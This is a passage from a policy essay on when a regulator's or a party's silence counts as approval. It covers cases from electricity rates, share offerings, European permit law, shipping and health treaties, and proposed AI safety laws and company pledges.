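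The consumer group Public Citizen and the state of Connecticut complained that suppliers had used their market power to raise prices. FERC asked ISO New England for more information and received it on 17 July. Sixty-one days later, FERC's secretary announced that the rates had taken effect by operation of law. FERC had four members at the time, and they had split evenly. Two thought the evidence of market power called for an examination of the rates. The other two, including the chair, would have approved the rates. The chair thought FERC had no authority to ask whether the prices were reasonable if the auction had followed rules that FERC had already approved.

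The D.C. Circuit dismissed the challenge in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*. Following the Verizon case, Brown (2016) held that a deadlock is not an order and that the secretary's notice only described the deadlock's effects. Courts can also review an agency's failure to act, but only if a statute required the specific action, and the statute here let FERC choose whether to hold a hearing. Brown called the chair's view of FERC's authority "questionable at best", but she had no power to rule on it. Any remedy for the unfairness would have to come from Congress.

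The challengers could still file a complaint against the rates now in force. But FERC's silence had shifted the burden of proof to the customers' side, so the challengers would have to prove that the rates were unlawful. They also expected to face a stricter legal test.

They had tried to rely on a statute about casinos on tribal land. Under that law, an agreement between a tribe and a state counts as approved if the Secretary of the Interior does not respond within 45 days, "but only to the extent" that it is consistent with the statute. The D.C. Circuit had held in an earlier case that these words require the Secretary to reject unlawful agreements, and that opponents can therefore challenge a failure to reject one. Brown found no such requirement in the electricity law, which merely declares unreasonable rates unlawful.

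The difference is useful to anyone drafting a rule for AI safety plans. The casino law shows that Congress can use a single clause to set the limit suggested by Judge Goldblatt's point about default. The same clause can also determine whether a court will hear opponents' challenges.

### Treating a deadlock as an order

Congress provided a remedy for electricity rates in 2018. If FERC lets the 60 days run out because its members are split two to two or it has too few members to act, its inaction now counts as an order accepting the new rate. People harmed by the rate can ask FERC to reconsider, and can appeal if the deadlock continues. Each commissioner must also put their views on the record in writing.

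In 2023 the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to apply the amendment, according to the American Public Power Association. The dispute concerned PJM, which runs the grid for about 50 million people in thirteen states and the District of Columbia. Some of those states subsidized nuclear or renewable power stations, which could then bid low in PJM's capacity auction. In 2019 FERC voted two to one to order PJM to raise many of those bids to a minimum price. PJM filed a much narrower rule in July 2021. After the commissioners split two to two, the new rule took effect in September.

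In *PJM Power Providers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023), the Third Circuit rejected two arguments about how it should review the rule. Associations of power generators argued that the court had to strike the rule down as arbitrary because a deadlocked commission has no reasons. Under that approach, anyone could have cancelled a rate that took effect by silence just by suing, which would have defeated the 60-day rule. Two state utility commissions wanted the judges to decide for themselves whether the rule was reasonable, but the judges would then have replaced FERC's judgment with their own.

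The court instead applied the same deferential test it would have used for a majority decision, and took the reasons from the commissioners' statements. The two members who favoured the rule had argued, in 86 pages written together, that ignoring the subsidized power stations could, among other things, cost consumers $3.4 billion by 2030, because PJM would buy capacity it did not need. The court found their explanation adequate and upheld the rule.

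The amendment clearly helped the losing side, because commissioners had to explain the outcome and a court examined their explanation. But the default still determined which commissioners' explanation the court deferred to. Two commissioners had concluded that the rule was unlawful. If a tie had meant refusal and the court had applied the same test, the rule's supporters would have had to overcome those two commissioners' reasons.

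Law360's *PJM Power Providers Group v. FERC* (2023) reports that the Third Circuit judges suggested at the January 2023 hearing that the amendment might be unconstitutional. In their opinion, they were less concerned about ties. FERC can act with three members present, so two votes can already make a majority, and it is not so strange for two members' views to prevail. The court did not decide what would happen if FERC had too few members to act and one commissioner's opinion had to stand for the whole agency.

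The amendment is also narrow, covering a tied vote or a missing quorum but not a fully staffed commission that neglects a filing. An AI regulator with a single head could not have a tied vote, so neglect would be the main worry. A legislature could adapt the idea by requiring the head, after each missed deadline, to publish a statement of who had read the safety plan and what they had concluded, or to disclose that nobody had read it. A court could then review the approval, though it would probably find little reasoning to defer to.

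### Share offerings while the regulator was closed

Most American federal agencies closed for 43 days from October 2025 because Congress had not agreed on funding. The shutdown was an unplanned test of approval deadlines that keep running while a regulator's staff are away. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the sale of shares to the public, furloughed over 90% of its staff and kept about 390 people for urgent work, according to Carrier Management (2025).

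A company that wants to sell shares to the public files a registration statement describing its business and finances. Under section 8(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, the statement automatically takes effect 20 days after filing. In normal times, companies prevent this by putting a "delaying amendment" on the cover page, as *Corp Fin’s Updated Shutdown Guidance* (2025) explains. They then answer the SEC staff's comments and ask the staff to declare the statement effective on a chosen day.

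So almost every company gives up its right to approval by silence. One reason is that the staff may catch a mistake that investors could later sue over. Another is that a statement taking effect automatically normally has to include the share price, and few companies want to set that 20 days before the sale.

On the eve of the shutdown, the SEC announced that it would not act on requests after 5:30 that afternoon (*Announcement Regarding Pending Registration Statements and Offering Statements* (2025)). A company could still remove the delaying amendment and wait 20 days. MapLight, a biotechnology company, did so on 6 October and named an exact price. Three days later, the SEC's staff made this route easier by saying they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that left out certain pricing information, because no staff were available to review the filings (Morrison Foerster's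 *What to Know About the Effect of the U.S. Government Shutdown* (2025)).

Bloomberg Government's *Most US IPOs Remain In Limbo Despite SEC’s Shutdown Fix* (2025) reported that advisers still expected only a handful of companies to benefit. By 17 October seven companies had chosen the 20-day route, according to Insurance Journal's *Shutdown Stalemate Brings IPO Holdouts Off the Sidelines* (2025). They included the electric aircraft maker Beta Technologies and the travel software company Navan. Navan filed on 10 October with a price range instead of an exact price, and its shares began trading on 30 October after it raised about $923 million.

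Companies whose financial year ends in December also had a reason to hurry. Their second-quarter accounts would be too old to use after 12 November, and they would then have needed the SEC to review newer figures, as IFR's *US IPO market hacks the government shutdown* explained.

When the SEC's staff returned on 13 November, companies had filed over 900 registration statements in their absence. *Corp Fin Publishes Post-Shutdown Guidance on Registration Statements* (Morrison, 2025) reproduces the staff's guidance, which confirmed that statements without a delaying amendment would still take effect automatically after 20 days. A company that wanted an earlier date could restore the amendment and ask for one. The new guidance dropped an earlier warning that staff might ask companies to restore the amendment.

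Companies did not rush to escape review, which is reassuring. The 900 filings were of many kinds, so they don't show how many companies could have used the route to list their shares, but the number that chose it was plainly small. But these offerings are a poor sample of unread files. MapLight had made its filing public on 19 September, before the shutdown, and *IPO Prices After Registration Statement Effective Under 8(a)* (2025) infers that the staff probably had few comments left, if any. Eight or so offerings are also too few to show whether companies disclose less when nobody is checking.

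Securities law also gives silence a very limited effect. The company may sell its shares, but it remains liable for false or misleading statements, as the SEC's staff pointed out when they returned. Under another section of the 1933 Act, the fact that a registration statement has taken effect does not mean the SEC has found it accurate, and it is illegal to tell a buyer otherwise. A company therefore cannot use the missed review as a defence. This narrow version of deemed approval works tolerably for shares because misled investors can recover money, but money is a less adequate remedy for deaths or serious injuries.

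A shutdown of the same length would use up 43 of the 60 days in the AI safety plan example, leaving the regulator 17 days to review the plan and everything else that had arrived. Drafters of an AI law could easily avoid this by stopping the clock whenever the agency has no funding. Developers would object that a political quarrel could then hold up their models indefinitely. A compromise would be to keep the clock running during a shutdown only for minor updates to plans the regulator had already accepted.

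### Europe's general rule

The US Congress decides separately for each kind of filing what silence means. Several European countries instead have a general rule with a list of exceptions.

The European Union's Services Directive of 2006 covers licences for many businesses, from builders to travel agents. Under Article 13(4), if an authority does not answer an application in time, the licence counts as granted. The authority must set the time limit and publish it in advance. The limit runs only from when the application is complete, and the authority may extend it once, with reasons, before it expires. When the authority acknowledges an application, it must tell the applicant the deadline and, where the rule applies, that silence will count as approval. This notice goes to the applicant, who has an incentive to track the deadline, and not to the neighbours.

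A member state may choose a different default for an "overriding reason" of public interest, which can include the legitimate interests of third parties. The directive also excludes financial services, health care, transport and gambling, among other industries.

France had long treated an authority's silence as a refusal, to give citizens a decision they could challenge in court. In November 2013 Parliament reversed the general rule, making two months of silence count as acceptance. The new rule applied to national authorities a year later and to local ones in 2015.

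Silence still means refusal for most requests for money, for complaints, for disputes between the state and its employees, and for requests that no law or regulation provides for. The government can add other exceptions by decree to protect national security, public order, constitutional freedoms or France's international commitments, or for reasons of "good administration", which could cover a great deal. When the rule came into force, the government listed roughly 1,200 procedures in which silence meant acceptance, and there were more exceptions than that. French citizens therefore have to look up each procedure to find out what silence means, much as Americans do.

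The exception for requests for money keeps an overworked office from spending public funds by accident. The exceptions for the environment and for personal freedom rest on the argument that certain decisions require somebody to examine the facts.

The European Court of Justice accepted this argument in *Commission v Belgium* (2001). Several European directives required authorities to assess a project's environmental effects before permitting it, but Belgian regions had allowed some permits to be granted by silence. The court held that this breached the directives because the authorities had to examine each application individually.

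France's Constitutional Council had reached a similar result in 1995 over surveillance cameras. Parliament wanted a camera system to be deemed authorized if the prefect did not respond within four months. The council struck this down because of the risk to the freedom of the people the cameras would film. Those people were third parties to the application, much like the people at risk from an AI model, and the authorization procedure was there to protect them.

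### Unlawful permits granted by silence

European law mostly avoids the problem in the Verizon case, because it treats a permit granted by silence as an administrative decision. In France, Spain, Italy and the Netherlands, a neighbour can challenge such a permit in court much as they could a written one. The harder question has been what happens if the authority could not lawfully have granted the permit.

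Spain has long treated silence as approval for many applications, and its courts repeatedly dealt with unanswered applications for building projects that broke local planning rules. In 2009 its Supreme Court held that nobody can acquire a building licence by silence if the project breaches those rules. This protects the town, but it makes a licence acquired by silence much less useful, because the applicant cannot be sure of having one until someone has checked the project against the rules. In 2011 the government went further and made silence a refusal for most major building work, explaining that an authority's inaction should not lead citizens to believe they had gained rights contrary to the law.

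Italy's highest administrative court took the opposite view in 2022, holding that silence can create a building permit even if the project does not comply with the law. The authority can still annul the permit, but only through the ordinary procedure and within a limited time. An applicant can therefore rely on an Italian permit sooner, but some unlawful buildings will be left standing. Italy limits the damage by excluding fields such as the environment, cultural heritage, public health and national defence from its general rule.

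Under the Dutch rules, which date from 2009, the authority must announce a permit granted by silence within two weeks, so that neighbours find out about it. Within six weeks of the announcement, it may add conditions or withdraw the permit if necessary to prevent serious harm to the public interest, but it must compensate the applicant. This is an attractive compromise for reversible decisions, but not for the release of a model's weights.

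In 2024 the Netherlands dropped approval by silence for building and environmental permits when it merged its planning laws into a single statute. If the authority misses its deadline, the applicant can now claim penalty payments from the authority and ask a court to order a decision. Neighbours no longer bear the risk that a late authority will let a permit through without examining it.

It is much harder to tell whether any of these rules made permits arrive sooner. Authorities can still gain time by asking extra questions or refusing at the last minute. Governments also tended to introduce the rules together with online forms and shorter deadlines, so their effects are hard to separate. Nor can court cases show what share of permits granted by silence were unlawful, since nobody has a reason to sue over a harmless permit. But Spain and the Netherlands both tried approval by silence for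 building work and then gave it up, which suggests their legislators decided that the time saved did not justify granting permits unexamined.

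## Treaties, codes and company pledges: parties that do not object or do not sign

Spain and the Netherlands gave up approval by silence for building work, but governments still use silence to amend treaties. A treaty ordinarily binds only the states that have agreed to it, usually by ratifying it. Technical treaties go out of date, so many now let an amendment bind every party that does not object in time. Lawyers call this tacit acceptance.

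### How a ship safety rule takes effect

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, known as SOLAS, covers matters such as fire protection, lifeboats and radios on merchant ships. Article VIII of the 1974 version, reproduced in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, sets out how its technical rules change:

1. A government proposes an amendment. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, circulates it at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it.
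2. The committee adopts the amendment by a two-thirds majority of the treaty's parties present and voting. At least a third of the parties must be there.
3. The IMO sends the text to every party, which starts the objection period. It lasts two years unless the committee sets a different period of at least one year.
4. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
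5. Otherwise it counts as accepted. Six months later it binds every party except those that objected and have not withdrawn their objections.

The UK government's *TS 5.2020 Amendment Int Conv SOLAS 1974* (2020) reprints a set of amendments that were due to take effect on 1 January 2013, after an objection period that ended on 1 July 2012.

Suppose the treaty has 150 parties and only 50, the minimum, attend the committee's vote. If all 50 vote, 34 of them can adopt the amendment, and 51 parties must then object to stop it, or fewer if the objectors have large fleets. If 40 parties with small fleets object, 50 write to accept and 60 do nothing, the amendment binds the 110 parties that did not object. If the treaty had required two thirds of the parties to accept, the amendment would have failed, because it would have needed 100 acceptances and received only 50.

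A government can object simply by giving written notice, but other governments then no longer have to recognize its ships' safety certificates on the matters the amendment covers, which may cause trouble for its shipowners. A government that only needs more time can instead exempt itself, usually for up to a year, and its certificates remain valid abroad.

Amendments to the treaty's articles, including the article on amendments, and to the opening chapter of its annex need express acceptance by two thirds of the parties, so silence is not enough. These amendments bind only the parties that accept them.

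### Why governments stopped waiting for a yes

The 1960 version of SOLAS required express acceptance for amendments. Governments adopted amendments in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973, but according to IMO's *Conventions*, none received enough acceptances to take effect. Governments eventually put the changes into a new convention in 1974. Under tacit acceptance, amendments generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

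The 1960s failures were probably due more to inertia than to opposition, since governments had voted for the amendments. An acceptance has to pass through a ministry and sometimes a parliament, and few politicians benefit from speeding up a technical rule, such as one about lifeboats. The problem is worse for treaties with many parties. The IMO points out that amending a convention usually took more acceptances than bringing it into force had.

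This procedure is one of the better uses of deemed consent. Each government ratified a treaty that says what its silence will mean, much like a board member who joined on those terms, and the procedure meets most of Simmons's conditions. The awareness condition is the most in doubt, since a small country may have one official for all of its shipping treaties. National parliaments also lose some control, because a parliament that approved SOLAS decades ago may never see the rules that now bind the country's ships.

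### A dispute over the default

Abashidze's *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions* describes tacit acceptance as a way to keep up with the changing needs of shipping. In October 2025 governments disagreed about whether it was also suitable for a much larger change, the IMO's Net-Zero Framework, which combined a fuel standard with a charge on ships whose greenhouse gas emissions exceed a limit. The IMO was due to adopt the framework as an amendment to MARPOL, its treaty on pollution from ships, which also allows tacit acceptance.

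Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed explicit acceptance instead. There was a reasonable argument for this. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) accepts that the framework is a major change, because it would require expensive fuels that are not readily available and collect vast sums for a new fund.

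BIMCO, an association of shipowners and other shipping companies, still wanted tacit acceptance. The draft's fixed dates began just after a 16-month acceptance period. Explicit acceptance would have left shipowners unsure when or whether the rules would start, and some duties might have applied retroactively. The meeting never voted on the question because it adopted Saudi Arabia's motion to adjourn for a year, by 57 votes to 49. BIMCO stressed that the adjournment set no precedent against tacit acceptance.

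Governments have since put off the decision a second time, and the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) says talks will continue in 2027.

The default also matters when one government pressures others. WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* reports that the United States had threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed a global fee. A government that feared these penalties could do nothing, which would help defeat the fee under explicit acceptance but help it pass under tacit acceptance. With tacit acceptance, the government would not have to send a letter that the United States might notice.

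An international agreement on AI could copy the division in SOLAS. Computing thresholds and lists of required tests will go out of date quickly, so the agreement might treat a government's silence as acceptance of updates to them. New duties or payments would need each government's express agreement. The shipping dispute suggests that governments will argue about which changes are technical.

### The health regulations

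Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report and respond to outbreaks, an amendment binds every party that does not reject it in time. A rejection exempts only the state that sends it, and the amendment still binds the others no matter how many states reject it.

The World Health Assembly adopted amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. Among other changes, they created a new alert level called a "pandemic emergency". The WHO formally notified governments on 19 September 2024, which gave most of them ten months to reject the amendments and meant that the amendments would enter into force on 19 September 2025.

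The United States sent its rejection on 18 July 2025, the day before the deadline. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and secretary of state Marco Rubio objected that the amendments were vague and threatened American sovereignty. President Trump had already announced that the country would leave the WHO, but silence would still have bound it, because it was a party to the regulations. The Biden administration had joined the consensus on the amendments a year earlier. Tacit acceptance therefore tends to hold a new government to its predecessor's position unless it notices the deadline and objects.

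Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had more time because they had rejected an earlier amendment that shortened the rejection period from 18 months to ten.

The same organization uses express acceptance for larger commitments. The Pandemic Agreement that the Assembly adopted in May 2025 needs 60 ratifications to take effect and will bind only the countries that ratify it.

### Bodies that one objection can stop

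NATO makes joint decisions by consensus, and no member can opt out of them. Under its silence procedure, the secretary general circulates a proposal with a deadline, and the proposal passes if no member "breaks silence" by objecting in time. This saves a meeting and lets a government tolerate a decision that it would rather not endorse in public.

In February 2003, shortly before the Iraq war, NATO's secretary general used the silence procedure for a proposal to begin planning Turkey's defence. France and Belgium objected just before the deadline, and Germany supported them. The allies reached agreement six days later in a committee that did not include France.

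The US Senate can similarly pass a bill without a recorded vote if a senator asks for unanimous consent and nobody objects. The chamber is often nearly empty, but party staff usually ask every senator's office beforehand whether it objects, so an office that does not reply may have helped to pass the bill.

Unanimous consent suits a bill about 3.5 acres of land in Paducah, Kentucky, which a boys and girls club needed for its expansion. In the debate, reproduced by congress.wiki (2026), a senator argued that this was the proper use of unanimous consent because the matter was local and involved no national regulation. The Senate passed the bill with the words "Without objection, it is so ordered" (GovInfo).

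On 16 September 2026, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, also sought unanimous consent for a bill requiring an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI models. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected that the requirement might reach search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul instead proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

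Thirteen days later Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill, not yet numbered, that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and he wanted a role for independent judges and federal standards that also dealt with the "patchwork" of state laws. He said he was working with senators from both parties on his own bill about catastrophic risks from AI.

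Warner said he had not spoken to any senator who thought Congress did not need to act, and Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety. The objection is therefore weak evidence of what most senators wanted. Warner can still seek an ordinary vote on the bill, although he would usually need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Warner intends to keep trying, according to Belmore (2026), *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

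| Procedure | Effect of one party's silence | Effect of one party's objection |
|---|---|---|
| SOLAS, technical rules | The amendment binds that party | Usually frees only the objector |
| International Health Regulations | The amendment binds that party | Frees only the objector |
| NATO's silence procedure | The proposal can pass | Stops the proposal |
| Unanimous consent in the US Senate | The bill can pass | The bill needs an ordinary vote |

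A rule that lets one objection block a change for everyone protects minorities well, but it suits only decisions that can wait or that hardly anyone opposes. The SOLAS rule works despite a few objectors because some ships can follow the old rule while others follow the new one. An international limit on dangerous AI models might not work with objectors, since an objecting country could become the obvious place to build them.

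### Companies that do not sign

AI companies have signed several voluntary codes and accords, none of which counts a company's silence as signing. The consequences of not signing depend on whether a law backs the code.

The European Union's AI Act already imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which concerns only the most capable models.

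Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta publicly refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Meta must still obey the Act. As a non-signatory, it has to use some other adequate means to show the European Commission that it complies, and the Commission has suggested comparing the company's own measures with the code's. The Commission has also warned that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information, and it can take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. Meta's legal position would be the same if it had stayed silent instead of refusing to sign. This works like a mild penalty default, because a company that stays out has to explain more about its methods.

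The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are not backed by any such law and apply only to companies that signed. The signatories, later 20, promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

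Signing had limited consequences too. Only about a dozen of the 20 had published a framework by early 2025, and the others faced no penalty. The published frameworks and their contents are therefore much better evidence of what the commitments achieved than the list of signatures.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. President Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. According to Roll Call, the accord states that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely and that turning its steps into law over time may make sense. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories.

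Roll Call reports that Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch that day, but Amazon is not on the list of signatories. Its failure to sign has no legal effect, and a later statute could bind Amazon whether or not it had signed.

### Companies that revise their own promises

When a company changes its own safety policy, nobody outside the company has a right to object, so the company does not need to decide whether anyone's silence means acceptance. The revision takes effect on the date the company chooses, often the day it publishes the new text.

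In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety goals, called a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and on regular reports on its models' risks.

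Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It also said that the science of testing models was less clear than it had hoped, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

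Critics replied that a promise to pause is useful precisely when it is hard to keep, and that Anthropic had given it up as that moment approached. Chris Painter of METR, a research group that tests AI models, welcomed the emphasis on openness but worried that, with clear thresholds gone, danger could grow gradually without any single event that forced the company to stop.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, and a company that no longer intends to keep a promise does better to say so than to break it quietly. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so it could have foreseen much of the problem. The new condition also seems hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had signed. Those commitments make no exception for a company with close rivals, but nobody had the standing to hold Anthropic to them.

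The change had express approval, but from people who owe duties to the company. The previous version of the policy required Anthropic's board to approve revisions, after consulting a trust that appoints some of the directors. Customers did not accept the new policy by continuing to use Claude after 24 February, and they may not have known about it.

A revision has more legal weight in California, where a large developer must follow its published plan but may change it without anyone's permission. The developer has 30 days to publish a change, so it may stop applying a safeguard up to a month before the public learns of it. Anthropic has a separate document for the California law, so version 3.0 did not by itself change the company's duties there.

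## AI laws and bills: what happens when the government does not answer

Under most AI laws and bills, including California's, the government's silence about a safety plan has no legal effect. Under a few, a public authority must decide by a deadline, and missing it has a legal consequence. The main one in force, part of the EU AI Act, covers plans for testing AI systems rather than frontier developers' safety plans. Members of Congress have proposed several others, but none had become law by early October 2026.

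### Testing plans under the EU AI Act

Article 60 of the AI Act applies to companies that want to test a high-risk AI system on real people before selling it. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring borrowers and some police work. The company must submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority (the national body that checks products on sale) in the country where the test will take place. The Act defines the plan as a document that describes the test's aims and methods, the places and people it covers, its length and how the company will monitor it (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 60a*).

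Under Article 60(4)(b), the authority must approve both the plan and the test. If it does not answer within 30 days, both count as approved. But if national law does not provide for tacit approval, the company still needs an authorization. When an authority does not answer, a company can therefore start its test in some countries but not in others.

It is not always clear which countries fall under the exception. In Germany, for example, silence counts as approval only where a specific law provides for it. One could argue that the AI Act is such a law, or that its drafters meant the exception to cover countries like Germany. Unless national legislation settles the point, a careful company would wait for a written answer.

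The article also does not require a check that a submission is complete, and it does not define "an answer". A letter on day 29 asking for more data would probably count as an answer, and the article sets no new deadline after that. An understaffed authority could therefore avoid deemed approval with very little work.

The other safeguards apply whether the approval is express or tacit:

- The company must register the test in an EU database, though tests of police and border systems go into a section closed to the public.
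- The company must have an establishment or a legal representative in the EU.
- The test may last six months at most. The company can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why.
- Participants must give informed consent, and can withdraw at any time without a reason. The police can do without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved.
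- Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard what the system decides.
- After a serious incident, the company must report it and fix the problem at once, or else suspend or end the test.

The authority can inspect the test without warning, and the company is liable for any damage.

These conditions resemble the safeguards on American drug trials, except that a drug trial also needs an ethics board's express approval. Article 60 preserves any ethics review that other laws require but does not add one, so a test could begin without anyone outside the company having read the plan. Consent may also be weaker; a job applicant, for example, might worry that refusing to take part would hurt their chances.

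The Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 60 does not appear to be among the postponed provisions. The rule is therefore about two months old, and there has been too little time to tell how often authorities miss the deadline.

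Frontier developers cannot use the EU AI Act's deemed approval rule to get their safety plans approved, because their own duties under the Act include no step at which the European Commission approves a plan before release.

### Agreed plans for cars and aircraft

The 2026 amendment also added Article 60a, which covers AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as cars, aircraft and trains. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 60a AI Act*, each member state may allow real-world tests of these systems outside the Act's supervised testing programmes. A state that does so must adopt a framework for the tests and notify the Commission before using it. The framework must require a testing plan "to be agreed between" the company and the authority.

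Under Article 60a, a company whose plan gets no answer has to keep waiting, because the authority has not agreed to the plan. The cross-references support this reading, since Article 60a incorporates the conditions in points (d) to (j) of Article 60(4) but not the 30-day rule in point (b). A member state might try to provide in its framework that silence counts as agreement, but this would be hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 60a and its omission of the 30-day rule.

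The borrowed list also stops just before point (k), which requires that people be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The drafters may have left it out because nobody can reverse a car's decision to pull out in front of a lorry. If so, the two articles allow deemed approval where mistakes are easier to undo and require agreement where they are harder to undo. The articles may also require agreement because the authorities for vehicles and aircraft have long had their own approval procedures and would not have wanted a 30-day limit on them.

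Article 60a sets no deadline for reaching agreement, but it requires the authorities to cooperate with one another in good faith and to remove practical obstacles, including in the procedures for using public infrastructure. A company that has waited for months could cite this duty, but there is no set date after which it could complain of delay.

### Senator Romney's 90-day review

In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), the first American bill to come close to deemed approval for frontier models. It would have created a safety review office in the Commerce Department, headed by a new under secretary. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if they were general-purpose or built for subjects such as biology or cyber operations.

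A developer would have tested its model with an evaluation that the office had designed, then sent the office the results and a written notice. The under secretary "may initiate a review" and would have had to finish it within 90 days of accepting the notice.

People have described the bill as containing a "presumption of approval". No clause uses those words, but two provisions together had that effect. The first let the under secretary prohibit a model only after a review had found that it posed insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The second made it illegal to deploy a prohibited model. Without a review, the under secretary could not prohibit a model, so the developer could release it.

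The bill does not ban developers from releasing a model during the 90 days. A developer that gave notice on 1 March could apparently have released its model on 2 March, unless the Secretary of Commerce had set a waiting period by regulation. The sponsors called the procedure a "pre-deployment review", so they presumably expected a wait, but they left it to the regulations.

The 90 days ran from the day the under secretary accepted the notice, and the bill set no deadline for accepting it. If the regulations had made developers wait until the review ended, an official could have held up a model indefinitely by not accepting the notice.

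The under secretary could probably still have prohibited a model after the 90 days, because American courts often let an agency act late when Congress has set no consequence for missing the deadline. The developer would also have had no finding that its model was safe. The bill is therefore an example of the narrow kind of rule, under which silence only leaves the developer free to proceed.

Once the under secretary had prohibited a model, silence would no longer have meant approval. The developer could have asked for another review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, each with a 90-day limit, but the prohibition would have stayed in place if the official missed the deadline. The FDA's clinical holds work the same way. This makes sense because an official has already found a serious flaw, and a missed deadline is not evidence that the developer has fixed it. Anyone who knowingly released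 a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

The bill would have required annual reports to Congress on the number of reviews and their outcomes. It would not have required a count of the notices that nobody reviewed, so Congress might not have learned how many models had gone ahead only because the government had not answered. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

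### Silence as permission to ignore a rule

Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, is more explicit about silence, but for a different kind of request. Under the text in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), a company with an AI product could ask the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy for a temporary exemption from federal agencies' rules. The office's director would have 14 days to send the request to each agency whose rules were involved. Each agency would then have 90 days to approve or deny it, and could ask for one 30-day extension.

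If the agency sends no decision in time, the director "shall presume" that its head does not object and "may proceed with the application". For a request filed on 1 March and forwarded on 15 March, the presumption would apply after 13 June, or after 13 July with the extension.

This is still not quite an approval, because an exemption would take effect only once the company had signed a written agreement with both the director and the head of the agency. The agreement would have to set out how the company will reduce the risks described in the agency's record of its decision. An agency that did not answer would have left no such record, so it is unclear which risks the agreement would cover.

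It is also unclear what would happen if the agency head did not sign the agreement. A court might decide that the presumption would be pointless if an agency could defeat it by ignoring the agreement too. But it might equally decide that Congress wanted at least one signature from the agency that wrote the rule.

The bill makes silence the easiest response for a busy agency. To refuse a request, the agency must record:

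- how the exemption could cause harm to health and safety, economic damage, or unfair or deceptive trade practices;
- how likely this is;
- why it could not approve part of the request or ask for changes;
- the information it relied on.

An approval requires a record too, covering the foreseeable risks and the protections for consumers. If an agency received ten requests but had the staff to write only three records, it would be presumed not to object to the other seven.

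A refusal would not be final either, because the company could appeal to the director, who could approve the request over the agency's objection. The director could also submit requests personally, and if an agency refused one, the director would decide whether their own reply to the agency was good enough.

People harmed by an exemption might find it hard to challenge in court. The bill lists the actions that judges can review, including an agency's record of its decision and the director's failure to provide a written agreement. A company that has waited too long for its agreement can therefore sue. But the list does not include the presumption that a silent agency does not object, so the company's customers may face the same problem as Verizon's competitors, who had no decision for the court to review. The customers might still be able to use general administrative law to challenge the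 director's decision to grant the exemption.

An exemption lasts two years, and the company can renew it four times, for a total of ten years. The director must grant each renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken the agreement and cannot fix the breach. One missed deadline could therefore lead to an exemption that lasts ten years. The company would still have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours, and it could lose the exemption for breaking its terms.

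### Safety plans that nobody has to approve

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California in relying on published safety plans instead of approvals. Illinois's SB 315 appears to do the same. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* groups the three as closely related state laws. It lists them because Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, want a federal law to replace much of what these laws do.

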